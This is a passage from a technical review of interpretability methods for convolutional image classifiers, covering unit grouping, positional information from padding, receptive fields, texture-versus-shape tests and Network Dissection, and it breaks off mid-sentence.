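Two factors reproduce this table exactly. The first has unit weights (2, 1, 0) and strengths 2, 1, 0 and 1 at the four positions. The second has unit weights (0, 0, 3) and strengths 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each factor is a weighted group of units and a map of where that group is active. Several factors can be active at the same position, as they are at the ear tip. A unit can also have a positive weight in several factors, so this method, unlike NeuroCartography, can divide a polysemantic unit's activity among them.

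Ruling out negative numbers suits a ReLU network, whose activations are never negative. It makes the approximation less efficient, but the article reports that, in its authors' experience, the groups seem more independent and meaningful. A smaller k gives fewer factors, which are easier to inspect but lose more information.

The factors describe only the image that produced them, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that reusing them on another image would not be effective. If the activations of two units happen to rise and fall together across one photograph, the method can put the units in one factor even if they respond to different things in other images. Finding groups that keep their meaning across images requires data from many images, which is what sparse autoencoders are trained on.

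The article also notes that GoogLeNet's units seem unusually meaningful, which it could not yet explain. NeuroCartography's published results come from the same network, so neither set of examples shows that groups in other networks would be as easy to interpret.

### Clusters of activation vectors

In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) group positions instead of units. At each position in a layer, the outputs of all the filters form a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which describes the image patch around that position. Similar patches should produce similar vectors, so clusters of vectors may correspond to parts such as wheels and windows.

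They used VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, and built separate clusters for cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains. They cropped each photograph to the object, collected activation vectors from many positions and scaled each vector to length 1. They then used the k-means++ algorithm to divide the vectors into as many clusters as the layer had filters. The algorithm repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. Merging similar clusters in the fourth pooling layer left between 176 (for cars) and 257 (for motorbikes).

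A cluster centre assigns a value to every filter in the layer, so this method doesn't select a small group of units. The same filter can contribute to many clusters, but each position belongs to only one. In matrix factorisation, a position can contain several factors.

To test whether clusters corresponded to parts, Wang and colleagues used the distance between a patch's vector and a cluster centre as a detector. A detection counted as correct if it was close enough to the labelled part, for example within 56 pixels. They scored each detector by its average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector. This measure combines the fraction of detections that are correct with the fraction of labelled parts that are found, across all detection thresholds.

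The existing labels covered only a few points on each object, so the researchers also had people label parts across the whole object in roughly 10,000 images. The next table gives the average score of the best cluster and the best single filter for each of these parts.

| Object | Best single filter | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Motorbike | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Car | 0.36 | 0.53 |
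| Bus | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Aeroplane | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Merging left fewer clusters than filters, so the clusters' better results did not come from having more candidates to choose from. But the method built the clusters from photographs of one kind of object, which gave them an advantage over filters that the network uses for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The result also depended on whether the vectors were scaled. In an earlier version of the work, *Discovering Internal Representations from Object-CNNs Using Population Encoding* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), clusters for cars scored 0.48 on the sparser labels when the vectors were scaled to length 1 and 0.35 when they were not, while the best single filters scored 0.38. This suggests that the filters' relative activation carries more information about parts than their total strength. On aeroplanes, the clusters in that version did no better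 than single filters, with both scoring 0.24 before merging.

A classifier trained on labelled parts did even better. On the sparser labels for cars, Wang and colleagues report 0.58 for this classifier, 0.45 for the merged clusters and 0.38 for single filters. The vectors therefore contain information about parts that clustering does not fully recover.

Clusters and parts also don't match one to one. Many clusters respond to two, three or four parts that look alike, such as a car's side and front windows. A single part may have several clusters, such as separate ones for front and side views of a wheel. Some clusters detect the background, such as sky behind aeroplanes or tracks under trains. Wang and colleagues found other clusters of very similar patches, such as horizontal structures, that matched none of the labelled parts. A cluster of activation vectors is therefore best understood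 as a recurring appearance, which may or may not be part of an object.

### Connections and correlations

All the groups so far come from activations on images. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compares groups based on activations with groups based only on weights. It represents a network as a graph whose nodes are units and whose edges show how strongly two units are related.

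In the weight-based graph, an edge joins a filter to one in the next layer, and its strength is the sum of the absolute weights between them. Filters in the same layer have no direct connection, so they fall in the same group only if they connect strongly to the same filters in neighbouring layers. In the activation-based graph, an edge can join any two units, and its strength is their squared rank correlation across a set of images.

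Spectral clustering then looks for a division of the graph that cuts few strong edges. It approximately minimises the normalised cut,

$$\tfrac12\Big(\frac{c_1}{v_1}+\frac{c_2}{v_2}+\dots+\frac{c_k}{v_k}\Big)$$

where k is the number of groups, c₁ is the total strength of the edges between the first group and the rest of the graph, and v₁ is the total strength of all edges at that group's nodes, counting edges inside the group twice. Dividing by this total discourages very small groups. Hod and colleagues used 32 clusters for networks trained on ImageNet and 16 for smaller ones. They then split each cluster by layer.

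Correlation in this sense differs from co-activation. Squaring it treats units that rise and fall in opposition the same as units that rise and fall together. The measure also sums each filter's absolute values over the whole map before ReLU, which discards position and sign. A filter for dark-to-light edges and its mirror image for light-to-dark edges would then be perfectly correlated if neither has a bias, even though they are never active at the same position after ReLU.

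Hod and colleagues compared the importance and coherence of each group with those of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured importance by removing the group from the network, which they call a lesion, and recording the loss of accuracy. One measure of coherence was how strongly a single optimised image could activate the whole group. If one image activates all the units strongly, they probably respond to related features.

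The results below are for clustering across the whole network. A value of 1 means that groups scored the same as random ones on average, and 1.2 means about one and a half times the random score. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Basis of the groups | Importance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| | Correlations | 1.13 | 1.07 |
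| ResNet18, ImageNet | Weights | 0.93 | not reported |
| | Correlations | 0.98 | not reported |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| | Correlations | 0.93 | 1.33 |

VGG-16 was the only network where the average group in this table was more important than a random one. The other two networks still had more highly important groups than expected by chance, as measured by the average of −log p, where p is a group's rank among the random groups, expressed as a fraction. Very high-ranking groups raise this average sharply, so it can be high even when the typical group is unremarkable. For ResNet18, it was 1.42 with weights and 1.30 with correlations, compared with 0.98 expected by chance.

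The groups rarely specialised in particular classes. Hod and colleagues also measured how much the loss of accuracy after a lesion varied between classes. In VGG-16 this loss varied less than for random groups, with values between 0.79 and 0.88. Groups can therefore respond to related features without specialising in any one class, and a method that starts from class labels, as ExplaiNN's first round does, might miss such groups.

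Overall, scores did not clearly differ between groups based on weights and groups based on correlations. This matters for interpreting co-activation because the weight-based groups come from the network's connections alone, without any images. However, the two methods may have found different groups despite their similar scores, and on CIFAR-10, correlations produced much more coherent groups than weights did.

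That exception relates to the paper's warning about redundancy. If several units do nearly the same job, both methods will probably group them, and the group will look coherent and perhaps important without carrying out a more complex task. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy cannot explain everything, because correlations should detect it more readily than weights, yet correlation-based groups were not reliably better. This argument is weaker for the CIFAR-10 network, whose correlation-based groups were more coherent. They trained that network with dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly switching off units during training.

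Units can also be grouped by the effect of removing them. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* does this in small networks trained on images of digits, Japanese characters and clothing, and compares the results with grouping by activity. In the clothing network, the units most active on a class formed different clusters from those most selective for it. The paper concludes that a unit's activity, its selectivity and the effect of removing it are each insufficient alone to establish its importance.

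### Patterns with a limit on false discoveries

Later work on pattern mining offers another way to choose which co-activations to report. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling*, present FSR, an algorithm that searches for patterns associated with a yes-or-no label. They define the quality of a pattern P as

$$q_P=\Pr(P\ \text{and label}=1)-\Pr(P)\Pr(\text{label}=1)$$

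which is 0 if the pattern and the label are independent. If a pattern occurs in 30% of rows and the label is 1 in 50%, independence predicts that they coincide in 15%, and only a higher share would count as a positive association.

With millions of candidate patterns, some will look good by luck. FSR estimates how good a pattern can look by luck by creating a few tables that keep every row's features but have randomly drawn labels. It averages the highest pattern quality from each table and adds a safety margin to get a threshold. The user sets the maximum probability that the results contain any false patterns, a guarantee that ExplaiNN doesn't offer.

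Pellegrina and Vandin tested FSR on 12 standard data sets with up to 11 million rows. For a neural network, each row could be an image and each feature a neuron's activation. The label could record whether a class is present or a later neuron is active. FSR accepts conditions such as "between 2 and 5", so activations would not have to be reduced to 0 and 1.

An association can be statistically significant without improving compression. In the earlier 100-row example of ExplaiNN's score, A was active in 40 rows and B in 35, and an overlap of 24 rows was not enough for the rule A → B to shorten the description. But if A and B were independent, an overlap at least that large would occur about once in 40,000 times, so the association would pass an ordinary significance test. With a million images, even a very weak association can be significant. Unlike ExplaiNN, FSR does not aim to remove redundant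 patterns.

### What each kind of group can mean

| Method | What it groups | What a group can mean | What a group cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplaiNN | Neurons in one layer, linked by a rule to classes or later neurons | The neurons tend to be active on the same images | That the later layer uses them |
| NeuroCartography, clusters | Units in one layer whose activation maps overlap | The units may detect the same thing | That they agree on most images, or that they detect different parts |
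| NeuroCartography, embedding | Units in any layer that share top images | The units detect things found together | That these things are the same or form a whole |
| Matrix factorisation | Weighted units and positions in one image | The units respond in the same places in that image | That they belong together in other images |
| Activation-vector clusters | Positions with similar activation vectors | The patches share a recurring appearance | That this appearance is an object part, or that a few units encode it |
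| Clustering by weights | Units with strong connections to the same neighbours | The units may contribute to the same computation | That they are active together, or what they detect |
| Clustering by correlations | Units whose total responses vary together or in opposition | The units carry related information | That they are active at the same time or place |
| FSR | Conditions associated with a label | The association is unlikely to be luck | That it is strong, or that the network uses it |

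## Where in the image, and to how much of it, does a filter respond?

Each neuron in a convolutional layer is one filter at one position, so a group of neurons has a spatial layout. For the digit network, Fischer and colleagues mined rules from the digit labels to each convolutional layer, then drew the neurons in the rules' tails as coloured cells on each filter's map. These drawings are evidence about positional locality, meaning where in the image a filter is active. How large a patch a neuron needs is a separate question, and evidence on it comes from other methods.

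### Three filters in the digit network

The supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, shows the rules for three of the network's 60 filters. For filter 2 in the first layer, the rules pick out small groups of cells that several digits share. One group lies on the top-left stroke of 4 and 9, and another is at the top left of 2 and 3.

For filter 36 in the second layer, the groups follow horizontal strokes, such as the top stroke shared by 5, 9 and other digits. Fischer and colleagues conclude that this filter detects horizontal edges. Some captions give its number as 32, but the text and the main caption give 36.

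Filter 12 in the first layer is active around the digit instead of on it. A simple filter with a positive bias can behave this way. Suppose all nine weights are −1 and the bias is 0.5. MNIST's digits are white (1) on black (0), so the output is a constant 0.5 over empty background. Over a stroke, the sum is negative and ReLU turns it into 0. With a threshold of 0, the weak background output counts as active, just as a strong one would.

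The rules for such a filter would cover cells that some digits fill and others leave empty, such as the middle of a 0. They would leave out parts of the background that are black in every image, such as the corners, because the neurons there would always be active, and no rule can shorten the encoding of a column of 1s.

Fischer and colleagues compared the rules with two standard ways of displaying a filter. For filter 2, neither display revealed the shared strokes. The average activation maps, one per digit, show little more than the digit itself, and the filter's prototype looks like a maze.

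The prototype cannot show position. The filter has the same weights everywhere, so an image optimised to activate the whole filter repeats the preferred pattern wherever it fits. Average maps keep position but don't show which cells are active together. Suppose cells a and b are both active on the same 60% of 7s, while c and d are both active on a different 60%. The average map shows 0.6 in all four cells, as it would if the cells were independent. ExplaiNN could put a and b in one rule and c and d in another. It also searches for the digits that share a group, which a person would otherwise have to find by comparing ten maps.

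The rules therefore contain information that the other displays lack. Whether they show that the filters themselves prefer certain places is less clear.

### What weight sharing implies

In a layer without padding, a filter applies the same function f to every window of the image. Let w_p(x) be the part of image x inside the receptive field at position p. Then

$$P(\text{neuron at } p \text{ active})=P\big(f(w_p(x))>0\big)$$

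Without padding, a filter's response varies with position only because the image content does. If such a filter is active mostly at the top, that is because its pattern occurs mostly at the top of the images in that data set.

MNIST's digits are all about the same size and centred in the image, so their top strokes fall in roughly the same place. Any filter for horizontal edges, even one designed by hand, would be active along the top of a 5. The rules for filter 36 accurately describe where it is active on these digits, but they are not evidence that it learned to respond more strongly at the top. If the digit network uses no padding, the same is true of such rules for all its convolutional neurons.

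Shifting the images is a direct test. If every image moves a pixels down and b pixels to the right, a convolution with stride 1 gives

$$O'(d,i,j)=O(d,\,i-a,\,j-b)$$

so the activations move with the image. This property is called equivariance. After striding or pooling, it holds only for shifts that are a multiple of the distance between neighbouring neurons, which is four pixels in the digit network's second pooled map. A shift of one pixel can change the values as well as their positions.

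To test whether filter 36's preference for the top comes from the digits or the network, one could move every digit down four pixels and run the network again. The active cells would move down one row if the preference came from the digits, and stay at the top if it came from the network. Without padding, the cells are mathematically guaranteed to move with the digits away from the borders, so the test is more useful for networks with padding and for dense layers.

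Filter 36 responds the same way everywhere in the image, but the network can still use position because its dense neurons have a separate weight for each position.

Photographs also have regular layouts. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, note that photographers tend to put the subject in the centre, and that sofas tend to be at the bottom and the sky at the top. This could help explain why ExplaiNN found totem pole filters that were active only in particular places.

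### Position from padding

Most large networks pad each map with zeros so that convolution does not shrink it. The argument from weight sharing then no longer holds, because windows at the border include these zeros.

A 3×3 filter with −1s in the top row, 1s in the middle row and 0s in the bottom row responds only along the top edge of an image where every pixel is 1. At that edge, the filter's top row falls on the zero padding, so the output is 3 (or 2 in the corners). Everywhere else, the −1s and 1s cancel and the output is 0. A filter in the next layer can respond just below the edge, and each further layer can carry information about the edge further into the image.

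In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether position could be read from networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze the weights of VGG-16 and the 152-layer ResNet, and trained a small module to turn the networks' activations into a picture that brightens steadily from one side to the other. The target picture was the same for every photograph, so the module could succeed only if the activations contained information about position.

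The module's score is the rank correlation between its output and the target, where 1 is a perfect match. On photographs, the module scored 0.74 with VGG-16 and 0.93 with ResNet, but only 0.01 when it worked directly on the pixels. On plain white images, it scored 0.87 and 0.99 with the same networks. A white image has no sky or sofa to indicate position, so this information must come from the network.

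The next table shows the results on photographs when the module used only one of VGG-16's five blocks of layers.

| Block of VGG-16 | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| All five | 0.74 |

Later blocks have more filters, which could explain part of the increase, but blocks 4 and 5 have the same number. The pattern fits the idea that position information spreads inwards from the border layer by layer.

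When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16, the correlation for all five blocks fell from 0.74 to 0.38. The remaining 0.38 may come from the layout of the photographs. However, VGG-16 had learned its weights with padding, so removing the padding also disrupted the network in other ways. The experiment shows that position can be recovered from the activations, but not how much the classifier depends on it.

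Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether networks use position when it helps. They made small images with a red and a green block, and trained a four-layer network to identify which block was on the left. In the training images, red was on the left when the pair was near the top, and green was on the left when the pair was near the bottom. The network could therefore learn the order of the colours or just the height of the pair. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it.

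| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrapping round to the opposite side | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Enough zeros for every weight to reach every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The network relied almost entirely on height with the usual zero padding. It could not use height with either of the last two treatments, so its accuracy was the same on both test sets.

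The result for no padding is surprising because weight sharing seems to rule it out. It also appears to conflict with a follow-up study by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), *Position, Padding and Predictions*, which reports that networks cannot encode position without padding. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Without padding, no single neuron's output depends on where the neuron is, so a module that works position by position has no information about position to use. But Kayhan and van Gemert's network took the maximum over each whole map, and that maximum can depend on position.

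For example, suppose a 3×3 filter has only one non-zero weight, in its top left corner. Without padding, that corner never reaches the last two rows or columns of the image, so a bright pixel in the bottom right corner never activates the filter, while one near the top left does. The filter's maximum activation therefore shows roughly where the pixel is, even though every neuron applies the same function to its window. ExplaiNN's rules for the digit network concern single neurons, so this effect does not change the earlier conclusion about filter 36.

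Border effects can also reach far into an image. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in the top left or bottom right of a black square, added a black border, and trained networks to classify which corner the photograph was in. The 18-layer ResNet could still do this when the border was 128 pixels wide, which is farther than any pixel in a standard 224×224 image is from the nearest edge. Networks with random weights could do it only when the photograph was fairly close to the edge, while networks trained on ImageNet could do it from farther away, so training seems to strengthen the effect.

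The effect on ordinary classification was smaller. The researchers trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes, moved each test photograph diagonally by up to 64 pixels, and recorded how often two randomly shifted copies received the same label. For the 50-layer ResNet, the labels matched 90.2% of the time with the usual padding and 91.4% with enough zeros for every weight to reach every pixel. Adding smoothing before each reduction in map size raised agreement to 92.8%. Padding therefore explains only a small part of this network's sensitivity to shifts.

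### What untrained networks already do

Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, found that a network can often locate objects without training, so a map that is active mainly on the object does not by itself show that the network has learned to find objects. They ran photographs through a 50-layer ResNet with random weights and added up all 2,048 maps in the last convolutional layer. They then predicted a box around the object from the positions where the total was above average. A prediction counted as correct if its overlap with the labelled box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together.

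| Method | ImageNet | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as the box | 38.8% | 19.1% |
| ResNet-50 with random weights | 48.2% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 51.9% | 44.8% |

Many photographs contain one large object, so choosing the whole image, as in the first row, is often correct. The random network's improvement over that baseline was about 72% of the trained network's on ImageNet and 88% on the birds.

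Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that ReLU is more likely to set smooth regions to 0 as the network gets deeper. In support of this, accuracy fell to 36.6% and 18.1% when they replaced ReLU with the arctangent function, and shallower versions also did worse. But softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that never outputs exactly 0, worked at least as well as ReLU, so exact zeros can't be essential.

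The effect also depends on the network's design. A random VGG-16 scored 40.8% on ImageNet, barely above the whole-image baseline, and a random AlexNet scored 34.6%, below the baseline.

An untrained copy of the digit network would be a useful control for ExplaiNN. If rules from its random filters also followed the strokes that digits share, those strokes could explain much of the pattern, and only differences between the trained and untrained networks would be evidence of learning.

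### The effective receptive field

The receptive field is only an upper limit on the region a neuron responds to, because central pixels have more paths to the neuron than outer ones. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* measures the influence of a pixel x on a neuron y by the derivative ∂y/∂x, which is how much y changes when x changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is not negligible.

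Pixels near the center of a neuron's receptive field have more paths to the neuron than pixels at the edge. In a single row of pixels, a neuron after two layers of width 3 has a receptive field of five pixels, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to it. After three layers, the counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply, so after three layers the central pixel has 49 paths to the neuron and a corner pixel has one.

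As layers accumulate, the path counts approach a Gaussian, or bell curve. For n layers with kernels of width k, stride 1 and equal weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The effective width therefore grows with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical width grows in proportion to the depth. For 3×3 kernels, the formulas give the following widths in pixels.

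| Layers | Theoretical width | Width within two standard deviations of the centre | Share of the theoretical width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 7.3 | 66% |
| 20 | 41 | 14.6 | 36% |
| 80 | 161 | 29.2 | 18% |

The derivation also covers random weights if their variance is about the same in every layer. In simulations, the effective width grew roughly as the depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) derives the same square-root growth for filters with uniform weights by treating each layer as a step that spreads a pixel's value over its neighbours.

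Trained networks don't fully meet these conditions. Striding widens the effective receptive field considerably, and skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers, narrow it. The effective receptive field also grows during training, so the formula describes an untrained network better than a trained one. Derivatives measure only the effect of small changes, and covering part of an object is a much larger change.

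### Measuring receptive fields by covering the image

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) measured receptive fields in two trained networks by hiding parts of images. Both networks had the same design, similar to AlexNet, but one had learned to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, and the other to classify the objects in ImageNet.

For each unit, the researchers chose the images that activated it most strongly from a set of 200,000. They covered part of each image with an 11×11 patch of random pixels and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They repeated this with the patch in about 5,000 positions, three pixels apart, to map the regions that affected the activation. Then they centred each image's map on where the unit was most active and averaged the maps.

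The table gives the average width of the resulting regions in pixels.

| Layer | Theoretical | Scene network | Object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the first pooling layer, units responded to almost their whole receptive field. By the last pooling layer, the measured region was about 37% as wide as the theoretical receptive field and covered 14% of its area. The two networks had almost the same averages despite their different tasks. Widths in the last layer varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels.

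These measurements could be too low for some units. If a unit responds to either of two wheels, covering one may make little difference because the other still activates it. A small patch also hides little of a large outline. The method uses only the images that activate a unit most strongly, so it may miss other regions the unit depends on when its response is weaker. Still, the results are good evidence that units in the last pooling layer of these networks respond mostly to regions about a third as wide as the image.

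### Classifying photographs from small patches

If single units depend on fairly small regions, a network might be able to classify whole photographs from small regions too. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with BagNet, a version of the 50-layer ResNet with its receptive fields restricted to small patches. BagNet collects evidence for each class from all the patches and combines it without using their arrangement, so reordering the patches would not change a photograph's score.

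With patches of 33×33 pixels, each covering about 2% of a 224×224 image, BagNet's top five predictions included the correct label for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17×17 patches, each covering about 0.6% of the image, BagNet still matched AlexNet's accuracy.

These results show that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs. A network can therefore score well on ImageNet without representing how the parts of an object fit together, so high accuracy is not evidence of part-whole composition. BagNet adds up the evidence from an eye, an ear and some fur regardless of where they appear, so it would classify a dog just as well if its ear were below its mouth.

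Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks have improved on older patch-based classifiers mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy. BagNet's accuracy alone does not establish this, because BagNet can only use small patches, while an ordinary ResNet can use larger structures if they help. Finding out what an ordinary network uses requires changing the images and testing whether the network still recognises them.

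### Texture or local shape?

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to make images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks trained on ImageNet usually labelled these images by texture, while people usually labelled them by shape. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks have a built-in bias towards texture.

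Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this conclusion. They point out that the transferred "texture" often included colours, contours and parts of the object. It also covered the background, so the images contained much more texture than shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

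They also argue that the experiment measured which cue the network prefers, not which it relies on. A network that chooses texture over shape when the two conflict may still need shape to recognise an ordinary photograph. Their own test therefore removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy remains.

The researchers tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid (pieces about 75 pixels wide) or a 6×6 grid (about 37 pixels wide) and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

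| | 75-pixel pieces shuffled | 37-pixel pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but almost three quarters when small pieces of the image were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the apparent texture bias in the earlier experiment may have been this same reliance.

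However, the test removed much more shape than texture. By the study's own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the original texture, while shuffling the smaller pieces left only about 18% of the shape. ResNet-50 might have lost far more accuracy if smoothing had removed texture as thoroughly as shuffling removed shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them, and that shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces. The results are strong evidence that the network needs more than texture alone, but weaker evidence that it needs shape more than texture.

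Shuffling 75-pixel pieces of an image destroys the overall outline but leaves most details intact, and ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. When the pieces were 37 pixels, it kept only 28%. The network seems to depend on structures that fit within 75 pixels but often not within 37, such as a whole head rather than an eye.

This also suggests that an ordinary ResNet-50 does not work like a BagNet. The 37-pixel pieces are slightly larger than BagNet's patches, so if the network only added up evidence from patches of that size, shuffling the pieces should have done less damage. The comparison is imperfect because the artificial edges may have confused the network and BagNet's patches overlap, while the shuffled pieces do not.

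Architecture does not determine how much a network relies on local shape. With modern training, the same ResNet-50 design kept 62% of its accuracy on the small shuffled pieces, compared with 28% without it. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity with damaged images, since modern training often includes methods such as blanking out parts of a photograph. Other convolutional networks with modern training, including EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, still kept less than 25%.

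The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests with ResNet-50 networks trained on satellite and medical images. The satellite networks relied more on texture than networks trained on ordinary photographs did, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas. Most of the medical networks relied more on colour.

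## What does a single unit stand for, and when does it take a group?

The position and size of the patches that activate a unit don't reveal what it detects. In the simplest case, each unit detects one thing that people have a word for, such as lamps or striped cloth. Researchers could then name every unit and check whether the wheel units feed the car units. If a network spreads each concept over several units, researchers have to find the right groups first.

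### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well single units match human-labelled concepts. They used Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

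The method handles one unit at a time:

1. It records the unit's activation map for every image.
2. It finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the maps.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the image and marks the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. It compares the marked pixels with the labelled pixels of every concept.
5. It gives the unit the label of the best-matching concept, provided the match is good enough.

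The measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU), which is the Jaccard similarity of the marked and labelled pixels, with the counts added up over all images:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_{x}|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_{x}|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here M_k(x) is the set of pixels that unit k marks in image x, and L_c(x) is the set labelled with concept c. Suppose a unit marks 600 pixels in a photograph where a lamp covers 900, and 400 pixels are in both sets. The union is 1,100 pixels. In a second photograph, which has no lamp, the unit marks 200 pixels of a bright window. The intersection stays at 400 while the union grows to 1,300, so the IoU is 0.31. Responses to anything other than the concept therefore lower the unit's score.

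Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its IoU with a concept is above 0.04. How strict this threshold is depends on the size of the concept. Suppose a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels in the images compared. If the concept also covers 0.5%, an IoU of 0.04 requires only 8% of the marked pixels to lie on it, which is still 15 times the share expected by chance. If the concept covers 10%, the requirement rises to 81%. If it covers more than 12.5%, the unit can't count as a detector, however reliably it responds to the concept. A unit can also go unlabeled because Broden has no word for what it detects.

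Network Dissection uses only a unit's strongest responses. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 13×13 = 169 positions, and on average a unit passes the threshold at less than one of them per image. ExplaiNN counts every output above 0, which may include many weak responses that Network Dissection ignores. The label "lamp" and a rule that uses the same unit for images without lamps could therefore both be correct.

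### From colours to objects

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, also reports how people described the units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. One group described each of the 1,376 units from the image patches that activated it most strongly, and others checked the descriptions and accepted 882 of them. The table counts the accepted units by type of concept.

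| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Accepted, out of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

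Raters also judged the automatic labels from Network Dissection for these units. They found 37% of the labels descriptive in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% for the labels written by people.

The table partly supports the usual description of convolutional networks. Colours and textures account for almost all the accepted units in the first layer, and objects account for 59% in the fifth, but parts don't dominate in any layer. The third layer already has 109 object units and only 13 part units. We wouldn't expect this if the network first detected the nameable parts of objects and then assembled them.

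This network may have fewer part units because it learned to recognise scenes, and the parts of a scene are objects. In their 2014 study of scene networks, Zhou and colleagues found more part units in the same design trained on ImageNet's objects, with the largest share around the fourth layer. Another possible reason is that the useful parts of an object may have no name. Zhou and colleagues point out that mouths, eyes and noses are functional parts of a face, and that a network may divide a face differently.

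The scene network developed units that detect objects, even though its training labels named only scenes. Of the 256 units in its last pooling layer, Zhou and colleagues counted 15 that detect buildings, nine that detect people and six that detect lamps, each for a different kind of lamp. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a set of labelled scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most informative object. The network seems to have learned to detect the objects that help to tell scenes apart.

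Even in this favourable case, units and words don't match one to one. Six units share the label "lamp", and 115 of the 256 units don't detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that learning may have been incomplete, or that the network also uses textures or parts.

### Rotating the units

A skeptic could object that people find meaning wherever they look. An earlier study of image classifiers reported that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If that is right, the labels from Network Dissection are not evidence that single units are special.

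Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space, in which each unit is an axis and the activations at one position form a point. For example, suppose one unit outputs 1 for dogs and 0 for cars, and another does the reverse. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces two new "units". One is 0.71 times the sum of the old outputs, so it is 0.71 for both dogs and cars. The other is 0.71 times their difference, so it is positive for one and negative for the other. Together, the new units still contain all the information, but the first alone can't be used to distinguish dogs from cars.

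The researchers did the same with the 256 units in the fifth layer of the scene network, using a random rotation Q. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, then

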